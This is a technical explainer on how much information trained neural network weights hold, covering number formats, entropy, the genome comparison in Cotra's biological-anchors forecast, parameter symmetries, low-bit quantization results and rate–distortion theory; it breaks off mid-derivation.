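# How much information trained neural network weights hold, and how many parameters a genome is worth

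## Parameters, bits and the genome comparison

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly to reduce it. People usually give a network's size as its parameter count. OpenAI's downloadable language model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

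The size of a network's file is at best an upper limit on how much information its parameters hold, because engineers can delete many of the bits with little effect on what the network does. The amount of information depends on which quantity one measures and how much error one will accept. It also bears on an argument from AI forecasting. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered the hypothesis that a "transformative" AI model, meaning one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Any such comparison requires an assumption about how many bits one parameter is worth.

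### How a computer stores a parameter

A bit is a slot that holds one of two values, 0 or 1. A byte is eight bits. A string of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible patterns, so an 8-bit weight can take at most 256 values and a 4-bit weight at most 16.

*ZipCCL* (2026) describes a 16-bit format, BF16, as the one most commonly used to train large language models, with Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral as examples. The first bit of a BF16 number gives the sign. The next eight, the exponent, give its rough size as a power of two, and the last seven, the mantissa, give its position between that power of two and the next:

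$$\text{value} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times 1.\text{mantissa}$$

The weight 0.15625, for example, equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. Its BF16 pattern is 0 01111100 0100000. The first bit gives the positive sign, the next eight give an exponent of 124 (because 124 − 127 = −3), and the last seven, the mantissa, give the 0.25 in 1.25. The next larger BF16 number is about 0.1572, and any value between the two must be rounded to one of them. The older 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits but has 23 mantissa bits, which makes its steps 65,536 times finer. Training runs still use it where small errors would accumulate, such as when adding many small corrections to each weight.

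| Format | Bits per weight | Possible patterns | Size of one billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 4 gigabytes |
| BF16 | 16 | 65,536 | 2 gigabytes |
| 8-bit | 8 | 256 | 1 gigabyte |
| 4-bit | 4 | 16 | 0.5 gigabytes |

A 4-bit format has only 16 patterns, too few on their own to cover both large and small weights. OpenAI released most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, in which each weight has its own 4-bit code and every group of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale factor. The scale factor adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which gives the 4.25 bits per parameter in the model card. If 114.7 billion weights take 4.25 bits each and the remaining 2.1 billion take 16, the total is about 65 billion bytes, which matches the 60.8 GiB file size in the model card (a GiB is a little over a billion bytes). The same network entirely in BF16 would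 take 234 billion bytes.

### Entropy

Using the same number of bits for every weight is wasteful if some values are much more common than others. Suppose a network allows only the weights −1, 0 and +1, and half of its weights are 0, a quarter are −1 and a quarter are +1. A fixed-length code needs 2 bits per weight, because one bit can distinguish only two values. A better code represents 0 as "0", −1 as "10" and +1 as "11". The encoded stream is still unambiguous, so 100110 can only mean −1, 0, +1, 0. This code uses an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per weight.

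Entropy is the general form of this average. If value *x* occurs with probability *p(x)*, then

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

is the smallest average number of bits per value that any code can reach, provided that each value is independent of the others. In the example *H* is exactly 1.5.

BF16 weights have an entropy well below 16 bits, and nearly all of the redundancy is in the exponent. Most weights in a network have similar magnitudes, so a few exponents dominate. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only around 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the language models it examined, and that the eight exponent bits have an entropy of about 2.6 bits. *ZipServ* (2026) measured 2.57 to 2.74 bits in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The sign bit and the seven mantissa bits hardly compress, so the total is about 10.6 bits per weight. The file can therefore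 be compressed by about a third without changing any weight.

At 10.6 bits each, trained weights have almost the same entropy as random noise. *LCT* (2026) gives 10.464 bits for random draws from a standard normal distribution, rounded to BF16. The saving reflects the shape of the distribution, and an untrained network, whose weights typically start as random draws from such a distribution, would compress about as well. The 10.6 bits therefore don't measure how much a weight has learned.

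### The size of the human genome

DNA is a long chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds: A, C, G and T. Each base determines its partner on the opposite strand, so a base pair counts as one letter and takes 2 bits to record. Hackage's *Bio TwoBit* library documentation describes a common file format that encodes T as 00, C as 01, A as 10 and G as 11, so the sequence TCAG becomes 00011011, which is one byte.

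The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete human sequence in *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022). It has 3.055 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each makes 6.1 billion bits, or 764 million bytes. Rounded, the genome is 3 billion base pairs, 6 billion bits and 750 megabytes, the figure Cotra used. The genome browser at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) offers a complete sequence in the two-bit format as a 775M file, which also marks repeats.

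People often convert 3 billion base pairs into 3 gigabytes. That is the size of a plain text file, which uses one byte per letter, but it overstates the raw information by a factor of four. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the 3-gigabyte figure in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* contains the same number. The error doesn't weaken Patel's argument, which is that the genome is surprisingly small for something that builds a brain. It matters more when someone converts bytes into parameters, because the parameter count will also be four times too high.

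A second source of confusion is that most human cells carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. *On the length, weight and GC content of the human genome* (Piovesan, Pelleri and colleagues, 2019) gives 3.09 billion base pairs for one copy of each of the 24 kinds of chromosome, but 6.27 billion for a male cell and 6.37 billion for a female one. The 750-megabyte figure covers one set, and two sets take about 1.6 gigabytes. The second set adds little new information, since *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), by the science writer Dynomight, estimates that any two people's DNA is roughly 99.6 percent identical.

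Unlike BF16 weights, DNA barely shrinks under a code based on letter frequencies. Piovesan and colleagues found that G and C together make up 40.9 percent of the bases. If G and C are equally common, and A and T likewise, the entropy is 1.98 bits per letter instead of 2. Compression programs that also exploit repeats do better, though Dynomight says the best of them reduce the size by only about 25 percent.

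The genome anchor is the hypothesis that a transformative model would need roughly 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, and would use about as much computation to run as a human brain. Cotra combined it with five other hypotheses to estimate how much computation training such a model would take, and gave it a weight of 10 percent, according to a summary of the framework by the research group Epoch AI.

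Counting one parameter per byte converts the genome's six billion bits into 750 million parameters of 8 bits each. But a byte is a convention of computer design, with no special standing in biology or in neural networks. At the 16 bits of BF16, the same genome would equal 375 million parameters, and at 4 bits it would equal 1.5 billion. Cotra used the byte count for simplicity and allowed a margin of about a thousandfold either way, so a factor of two or four is well within the stated uncertainty. The harder problem is whether bits of storage are the right unit for the comparison at all.

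### Different weights, same function

In a network with one hidden layer (a single row of neurons between input and output), each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Copying every hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both original and copy doubles the file but leaves the output the same for every possible input, because each pair passes on exactly what the single neuron did before. Entropy would not detect this redundancy either, because it depends only on how often each value occurs and so misses the repetition of whole rows of values.

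Different weights can compute the same function even when the number of neurons stays fixed. For example, shuffling the neurons within a layer doesn't change the function, as long as each neuron keeps its own weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) uses this as its first example of a symmetry, which is a change to the parameters that leaves the function the same. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! orderings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and the total for a network with several hidden layers is the product of the counts for each layer. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits this result to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

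Rescaling works too, for some networks. Many use the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron that computes 3 × ReLU(2*x*) gives the same output as one that computes 6 × ReLU(*x*). In general one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the sum) by any positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α:

$$(w,\, b,\, a) \;\mapsto\; (\alpha w,\ \alpha b,\ a/\alpha)$$

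*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out this rule and the one for reordering. The first requires an activation function that scales with its input. ReLU does, but the older sigmoid and tanh functions do not, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. All the weight settings that compute the same function form what *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) calls a functional equivalence class. A file of weights records which member of the class training reached, but the network behaves the same whichever one it is.

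This detail takes up few bits, even though the number of possible orderings is astronomical. The neurons in a hidden layer of 4,096, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, can be arranged in 4096! ways, and specifying one arrangement takes log₂(4096!), or about 43,000 bits. The layer's 33.6 million weights take 537 million bits in BF16, so the ordering accounts for less than 0.01% of those bits. Rescaling frees one number per neuron, or 4,096 out of 33.6 million, which is a similarly small share.

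Rotations are a larger source of redundancy. After suitable preparation, one can rotate the internal coordinates of a transformer, the design behind current language models, without changing its output, by adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 8.4 million independent numbers to specify. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) describes a way to use this freedom to save space. The encoder uses bits already in the file to choose one of the equivalent rotations. The decoder works out which rotation was chosen and recovers those bits from it, so they don't have to be stored separately.

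So exact symmetries prove that storage size is the wrong definition of information, but reordering and rescaling account for very little of the excess storage. Larger savings have to come from changes to the weights that affect the network's behavior only slightly, which requires deciding how large an effect is acceptable.

### What "information content" can mean

The genome has the same problem of definition. Counting both sets of chromosomes, Dynomight arrives at 12 billion bits of storage space, an estimated 4.6 billion bits after the best general-purpose compression, and fewer than 120 million bits if the receiver already has a reference genome and needs only one person's differences from it. All three are correct answers, to different questions. For the weights of a neural network, at least five quantities go by the same name:

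- Exact storage is the fewest bits from which a computer can restore every weight without any change.
- Storage within an error is the fewest bits that keep the damage below a chosen limit, whether one measures the damage on the weights, on the outputs of each layer or on the model's behaviour.
- Capacity is the most bits of arbitrary data that training can make a network store.
- Description length is the number of bits it takes to send data, or a model, to a receiver under a code that both sides know in advance.
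- Recipe length is the size of the code, settings, random seed and data from which someone could produce the same weights again.

Recipe length is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, but the length of any working recipe is an upper limit on the complexity.

The five measures can differ greatly for a single network. Consider a billion untrained weights drawn from a random-number generator. Storing them exactly takes about 10.5 billion bits, but a few lines of code and a seed are enough to regenerate them. If only behaviour counts, almost nothing needs to be stored, because another random draw would be equally useless. Using the network's predictions to compress a message would save nothing. Yet its capacity is the same as that of any other network with the same design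 and training method, because capacity measures how much information training could still put in.

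## Rounding the weights of a finished model to four bits and below

Storing BF16 weights so that they can be restored exactly takes about 10.6 bits per weight. To see how much lower that number can go if small errors are acceptable, engineers use post-training quantization, rounding a finished model's weights to a short list of values and then testing the model again. This takes little or no further training, but most methods first run sample text through the model to measure the usual inputs to each layer. *Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this calibration data usually consists of 128 to 512 samples of generic text.

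### Round-to-nearest

The simplest method replaces each weight with the closest point on an evenly spaced grid. With *b* bits the grid has 2ᵇ points, stretched from the smallest weight in a group to the largest. Two numbers define it: the scale *s*, which is the distance between neighbouring points, and the zero-point *z*, which is the code for the value 0. A weight *w* gets the code *q*, and the computer later turns *q* back into an approximate weight *ŵ*:

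$$s = \frac{M - m}{2^b - 1}, \qquad z = \left[\frac{-m}{s}\right], \qquad q = \left[\frac{w}{s}\right] + z, \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z)$$

Here *m* is the smallest weight in the group, *M* is the largest, and square brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number. Any code outside the range 0 to 2ᵇ − 1 is set to the nearer end.

For the four weights −0.30, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.60, the scale at 2 bits is 0.90 / 3 = 0.30 and the zero-point is 1, so the grid points are −0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0.60. At 4 bits the scale is 0.90 / 15 = 0.06.

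| Weight | Weight ÷ scale (2 bits) | 2-bit code | Restored from 2 bits | Restored from 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.11 | 0.37 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

As in MXFP4, the shared scale adds a little to the size. Groups of 128 weights with a 16-bit scale are common, and they bring a 2-bit format to 2.125 bits per weight, or 2.25 if the file also stores a zero-point for each group. Smaller groups let each scale fit its weights more closely but take more bits per weight. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports clearly lower accuracy with groups of 1,024 than with groups of 32 or 64 in 3-bit tests on Qwen3 models.

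The label "2-bit" also usually applies to only part of the model. Sukthanker and colleagues, for example, left the final output layer in 16 bits, along with the table that turns words into numbers.

### Making the errors cancel

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight separately, but a layer sums many weights multiplied by their inputs, and rounding errors in that sum can cancel. Suppose the second and third inputs in the example are always equal. Then only the sum of their weights, 0.23, matters, and rounding both weights to 0 loses all of it. A better procedure rounds the second weight from 0.11 to 0 and adds the lost 0.11 to the third weight before rounding it. The third weight becomes 0.23, which rounds to 0.30, so the error in the sum falls from 0.23 to 0.07 without making the file larger.

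GPTQ, a method from 2022, does this for whole layers. It rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts all the columns it hasn't rounded yet so as to keep the layer's output as close as possible to the original. If *W* is the original matrix, *Ŵ* the rounded one and *x* an input from the calibration data, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (W - \hat{W})x \rVert^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\left[(W - \hat{W})\,H\,(W - \hat{W})^\top\right], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

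The matrix *H* records how large each input tends to be and which inputs rise and fall together. It is all that GPTQ needs from the calibration data.

GPTQ never goes back to a column it has already rounded. In *ReQuant*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this hurts the rounded model. Their program goes back through the codes of an already rounded model and moves each by one or two grid steps whenever that reduces the error in the layer's output. After several passes, a model that started from plain round-to-nearest did nearly as well as, or better than, one rounded with GPTAQ, a successor of GPTQ. The grid and the number of bits stayed the same, so part of the damage from rounding comes from badly chosen codes and is weak evidence of how many bits the model needs.

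### Outliers

One very large weight can make the grid too coarse for the rest of its group. If a weight of 6.0 joins the four in the example, the 2-bit scale grows from 0.30 to 2.10 and all four original weights become 0. Large inputs are a separate problem because they multiply the rounding error. An error of 0.1 in a weight changes the output by about 0.1 if the input is usually near 1, but by about 10 if it is usually near 100. Language models have a few input channels with such large values.

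Early methods stored the exceptions separately. LLM.int8() (2022) kept the largest inputs in 16 bits, and SpQR later did something similar for the weights whose rounding caused the most error. AWQ (2023) uses the rescaling symmetry to avoid mixing formats. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights that meet large inputs by some factor and divides those inputs by the same factor, which on its own leaves the layer's output unchanged. As long as the group's largest weight stays about the same, so does the grid, and the rounding errors on the enlarged weights affect the output less because they are multiplied by smaller inputs.

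Rotation spreads an outlier over many coordinates. A suitable rotation turns (6, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 3, 3, 3), which is much easier to round to a grid. QuaRot (2024) uses random rotations, and SpinQuant (2024) learns them. *SliderQuant* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these rotations merge into neighbouring weights, but others have to run each time someone uses the model, which adds some computation. It also reports that the first and last layers are the most sensitive to rounding, so a single figure for bits per weight averages over parts of the network that need quite different precision.

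Rotation removes outliers. Sukthanker and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotation lowered it from 5.70 to 3.01. But at 2 bits, the squared rounding error fell only slightly, from 0.281 to 0.250 as a share of the squared weights.

### Codebooks

A scalar method rounds weights one by one, so a pair of 2-bit weights has 4 × 4 = 16 possible positions, arranged in a square. Two weights are rarely both extreme, so the corners of the square are mostly wasted. A vector method lists 16 pairs in a table, called a codebook, and stores each pair of weights as the number of the closest entry. This also takes 4 bits per pair, but the entries can be placed where pairs are common.

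The benefit grows with the number of weights per entry. VPTQ uses 65,536 entries of eight weights each, so an entry number takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight before counting the codebook itself. On the rotated Llama weights, Sukthanker and colleagues measured an error of 0.118 for the best possible list of four single values, 0.109 for pairs, 0.098 for groups of four and 0.080 for groups of eight. The theoretical minimum for bell-curve weights at 2 bits is 0.0625. The ordinary grid has an error of 0.250, so more than half of the possible improvement comes from choosing the four values well, before any grouping.

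A table for much longer groups would be impossibly large, so the main methods build their codebooks from rules or smaller parts:

- QuIP# takes its entries from the E8 lattice, a very dense regular arrangement of points in eight dimensions.
- AQLM adds together entries from several learned codebooks.
- QTIP uses a trellis, a code in which each weight's value depends on its own bits and on those of the weights just before it, so that long sequences need no table.
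- YAQA can use the same trellis codes, but it chooses them by their estimated effect on the predictions of the whole model, while GPTQ looks at one layer at a time.

The rounding methods QuIP#, AQLM and QTIP date from 2024. Sukthanker and colleagues describe another method, YAQA, as the state of the art at 2 bits, and in 2026 they added a short stage of further training after it. Newer methods help less at 4 bits, and older, simpler formats are still common there. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports that the popular program Ollama downloads a 4-bit version of many models by default.

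### From four bits to two

Sukthanker and colleagues rounded three main models: Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters; Llama-3.1-8B; and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at each step. They averaged seven question-answering tests into one score. The generation score averages school-level maths problems and short programming tasks, where the model has to write out a solution. The table gives the question-answering score first and the generation score second. These results used ordinary web text as calibration data and no further training.

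| Model | BF16 | 4-bit scalar | 2-bit scalar | 2-bit YAQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.0 / 73.2 | 69.3 / 65.8 | 29.3 / 0 | 63.3 / 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 / 42.9 | 71.8 / 38.0 | 29.0 / 0 | 65.1 / 9.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.6 / 61.8 | 70.3 / 66.2 | 29.4 / 0 | 66.0 / 54.0 |

At 4 bits the models lose only 1.3 to 2.3 points on question answering, which is why people call 4-bit rounding nearly lossless, but Phi-4-mini loses 7.4 points on generation. At 2 bits the scalar methods, QuaRot and SpinQuant, score about 29 percent on question answering, the same as random guessing, and solve none of the generation tasks. YAQA recovers most of the question-answering score at nearly the same size (about 2.26 bits per weight).

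The generation score depends heavily on the calibration data. Using reasoning text instead of web text raised Phi-4-mini's generation score from 12.2 to 37.4 but lowered its question-answering score from 63.3 to 58.5. With the best calibration data for each score, the 2-bit models kept about 90 percent of their question-answering ability. Phi-4-mini kept 51 percent of its generation ability, Llama kept 62 percent and Qwen3 kept 100 percent. It isn't clear why Qwen3 did so well. Its mixture-of-experts design can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE, a smaller model of the same type, kept only about 64 percent.

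A short recovery stage then trains the codebook entries to match the original model's predictions, without changing which entry each group of weights uses. For the version of Phi-4-mini that Sukthanker and colleagues recommend, calibrated on a mixture of maths and web text, this raised the question-answering score from 61.8 to 63.8, compared with 71.0 in BF16. The generation score rose more, from 37.4 to about 49.6 in the version calibrated on reasoning text, compared with 73.2 for the original model.

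Some scalar methods do not collapse at 2 bits. *D²Quant* (Yan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of scales to the most sensitive matrices and corrects shifts in the layers' outputs. With this 2-bit scalar method, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.2 percent on seven tasks. Sukthanker and colleagues themselves got 57.3 percent from Phi-4-mini with EfficientQAT, which trains a scalar model further after rounding. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, EfficientQAT beat YAQA at question answering, by 69.0 to 66.0. Codebooks did better in most of these comparisons, but a well-chosen grid or some extra training also prevents the collapse.

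### Which abilities go first

The differences between abilities are clearest at 3 bits. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 combinations of model, method and bit-width, and calculated how much of its above-chance score each model kept. With GPTQ at 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 92 percent on commonsense tasks and about 79 percent on both knowledge and reasoning. Size mattered more than the type of task. At 3 bits, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept 88 percent overall and the 0.6-billion-parameter one kept only 31 percent. At 2 bits, no size kept more than 9 percent. The method also mattered. Llama-3-8B at 3 bits kept 39 percent with round-to-nearest and 89 percent with SpQR.

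Long chains of reasoning are especially fragile, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to 3 bits with AWQ. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 76.7 to 20.0 percent, and its score on a set of short Python problems fell from 92 to 41. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, it fell only from 50 to 48. AIME has just 30 questions, each worth more than three points, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Rounding with GPTQ did much less damage, giving an AIME score of 63.3.

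The rounded models also generated more text. The 3-bit AWQ version averaged nearly four times as much reasoning text as the original, which can cancel the speed gained from smaller weights. Some of the extra text is repetition. Sukthanker and colleagues found that a 2-bit Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.5 percent on hard maths problems, against 72.1 percent in BF16, and often got stuck in loops. A setting that discourages repeated words raised the 2-bit score to 63.4 percent and the BF16 score to 77.1 percent. The setting doesn't change the weights, so they must still have held much of the ability that seemed lost.

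Models still write code well when their weights are rounded to 4 bits. Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Quantize with Confidence?*, applied six methods to two 7-billion-parameter coding models and found that most of the programs they wrote still worked. Models rounded with AQLM matched or beat the originals, while those rounded with QuIP# did worst, mainly on complex prompts.

Rounding erases memorized text sooner than general ability. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that a 410-million-parameter model rounded to 4 bits lost nearly three-quarters of the passages it could recite but less than half of its general ability, measured by how well it predicted text. Given the start of a memorized passage, the original model continued it correctly for about 28 of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and the rounded model for about 12. Both losses are large because the model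 is small.

Small models show a similar pattern with rare words. Singh and colleagues tested 27 downloadable models on 429 rare English words, asking each model to use the word in a sentence and then define it. At about 2.6 bits per weight, a version of the one-billion-parameter Granite-4.0-H-1B used 89 percent of the words, down from 91, but correctly defined only 48 percent, down from 84. It could write sentences containing "dirge" but treated the word as a probable misspelling of "dire". All eight models below 2 billion parameters lost more on rare words than on common ones, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. Most models above 3 billion parameters lost little.

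Perplexity, the usual check on a rounded model, is a poor guide to this damage. Rounding raised it by similar amounts in two of these models, about 45 and 48 percent, but one model lost 4 percent of its definitions and the other lost 44 percent.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven compression methods, including pruning, on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using factual questions sorted by the popularity of their subject. Mild compression affected all the groups about equally. Under stronger compression, accuracy on popular facts fell by a larger share of its original level, although it remained higher than accuracy on rare facts. This conflicts with the idea that rare facts vanish first, but the two studies measured different things in models of different sizes, so both results may be right. The evidence that rounding harms hard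 reasoning early is stronger than the evidence about rare knowledge.

### Models trained on more data

If training packs information into the weights, a model that has seen more text should have less room for rounding errors. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern in models of 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens and then rounded with GPTQ. They fitted the increase in the model's loss (its error in predicting text) with

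$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters, *P* the bits per weight after rounding, and the other symbols are positive constants. Every bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. The two exponents *γ_D* and *γ_N* came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the ratio of data to parameters. Beyond a certain point, the formula implies, more training makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggested that longer training compresses more information into the weights. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the effect of data from more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

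Later tests point to another cause, the reduction in learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end of most training runs. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracked the rounding error through the training of public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error rose early, stayed fairly steady for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

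They also trained their own models, and reproduced the finding of Kumar and colleagues when the learning rate declined gradually over the whole run. When it stayed constant until a short final decline, the error grew more slowly with data at 70 million parameters and did not grow at all at 160 million. They attribute the difference to small steps, which let the weights settle in a narrower valley of the loss, where a small shift does more harm. Averaging the weights from several points late in training helps avoid this, and in one 3-bit test the averaged model did better after rounding than any version with a reduced learning rate. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, found that averaging more evenly over past weights works better when rounding to fewer bits, and emphasising the latest weights works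 better when rounding to more.

The amount of data may still have some effect, since the error did grow in the smaller model. But sensitivity to rounding is not a reliable measure of how much a model has learned, because two models trained on the same text can predict it about equally well and still differ in how much rounding they tolerate.

### An upper limit

If a rounded model still works, its file is large enough. At 2 bits per weight, Phi-4-mini takes about 1 gigabyte instead of 7.7 and keeps 90 percent of its question-answering score. A smaller file might do as well. Failure is weaker evidence that a file is too small, because the rounding method may be at fault. The same Phi-4-mini weights scored 29 percent with one 2-bit method and 63 percent with another. Singh and colleagues found that a 2.6-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced only strings of digits and fragments of text, and they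 couldn't tell whether the model needs more bits or something had gone wrong in making the file.

The limit also applies only to the tested behaviour and doesn't measure how many bits of information the weights contain. A model can pass a question-answering test after rounding has erased definitions and memorized passages that the test doesn't cover, so some of the bits that rounding removes did hold information.

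## How the number of bits depends on the error allowed

Tests of models with rounded weights only show that a given number of bits is enough. Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits with which any method could keep the error below a chosen level. Applying it to a network requires a statistical model of the weights and a definition of error, and the answer depends heavily on both.

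### The rate–distortion function

Let *W* be a weight, *Ŵ* its restored value and *d* a measure of the error between them. The rate–distortion function *R(D)* is the smallest number of bits per weight that keeps the average error at or below *D*. Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, give the standard form:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat w \mid w)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[d(W,\hat W)]\,\le\, D} I(W;\hat W)$$

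The mutual information *I(W; Ŵ)* is the number of bits by which knowing the restored value reduces uncertainty about the original. The minimum is over all rules for choosing restored values. Codes that treat very long lists of weights together can get arbitrarily close to this rate, and no code can go below it.

The minimum has a simple formula if *d* is squared error and the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Before anyone reads *Ŵ*, the uncertainty about *W* is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), the entropy formula for a continuous Gaussian. Afterwards only the error *W* − *Ŵ* is unknown, and its average square is at most *D*. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average square, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πe*D*). The rate must be at least the difference between the two, and suitable codes reach it:

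$$R(D) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad D = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}$$

Each additional bit per weight halves the typical error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. One bit leaves a squared error of 25 percent of the variance, two bits leave 6.25 percent, three leave 1.6 percent and four leave 0.4 percent. Zero error would take infinitely many bits, because a real number has infinitely many digits. A squared error equal to the variance takes no bits, because the decoder can fill in 0 for every weight.

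The formula also shows how many bits a rounding method wastes. An ideal code could match the 2-bit errors that Sukthanker and colleagues reported with fewer bits. It would need 1 bit per weight to match the ordinary grid (an error of 0.250), 1.54 bits to match the best list of four values (0.1175 on Gaussian weights), and 1.82 bits to match a codebook of eight-weight groups (about 0.080). A perfect codebook could therefore save less than 0.2 bits per weight compared with the eight-weight one, as long as the weights behave like independent Gaussian draws and all weight errors count equally.

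Gaussian weights also have a property that engineers call successive refinement. The first two bits of an ideal 4-bit description can themselves form an ideal 2-bit description, so nothing is lost by sending the coarse version first and the corrections later. Babaoglu and colleagues proved that this also holds for error measured on a layer's outputs. They used the idea to build a single file that works at several sizes, depending on how many of its codebooks the computer loads. Under this model, each bit reduces the error by less than the one before, and there is no point at which the information in a weight ends and noise begins.

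### Storage without error

A stored model's weights can be encoded with zero error in a finite number of bits only because the storage format has already rounded them. In *WaterSIC*, Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) put the entropy of the Llama 3 family's BF16 weights at about 10.5 bits per weight, in line with the figures given earlier. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) gives 11 to 12 bits for BF16.

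The value of 10.5 bits comes almost entirely from the number format. When a grid is fine, the entropy of the rounded values is roughly the entropy of the continuous distribution minus the average base-2 logarithm of the step size. The continuous entropy of a standard Gaussian is 2.05 bits. A BF16 number with exponent *e* has a step of 2^(*e* − 7), because the mantissa has seven bits, and the average exponent of a standard Gaussian draw is about −1.42. The entropy is therefore 2.05 + 1.42 + 7, or about 10.46 bits, which agrees with the figure in *LCT*. The same draws in the 32-bit format, which has 23 mantissa bits, would have an entropy of about 26.5 bits, but saving a network in this finer format doesn't add 16 bits of learned information per weight.

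*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* reports that models rounded to 4 bits per weight can still be compressed without loss, because a few of the 16 codes are much more common than the rest. So even at low precision, a format's nominal width can overstate how much storage the weights need.

### Reverse waterfilling

Squared weight error counts every weight equally, but an error in a weight affects the layer's output in proportion to the input it multiplies. A layer's inputs can be described by a set of directions, which are combinations of inputs that vary independently. If λᵢ is the average squared input along direction *i*, the squared error of the output is the sum over all directions of λᵢ times the squared weight error in that direction. Bits therefore reduce the output error more when they are used for directions where λᵢ is large.

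Suppose two weights each have variance 1, one along a direction with λ = 16 and the other along one with λ = 1. With no bits, the output error is 16 + 1 = 17. The table gives the error when an ideal code divides its bits equally and when it divides them to minimize the error. Fractions of a bit are possible because the code handles many such pairs together.

| Bits for the pair | Equal split | Output error | Best split | Output error |
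|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1.06 | 3 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 4.25 | 2 and 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | ½ and ½ | 8.50 | 1 and 0 | 5.00 |

The first two bits should go to the stronger direction, where the first cuts the error from 16 to 4 and the second cuts it from 4 to 1. Both directions then contribute equally to the error, so any further bits should be shared between them.

The general rule is called reverse waterfilling. It sets a water level τ and reduces the error in every direction to that level. Directions already below the level get no bits, and the decoder sets their weights to zero. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, derive the resulting limit for *n* directions:

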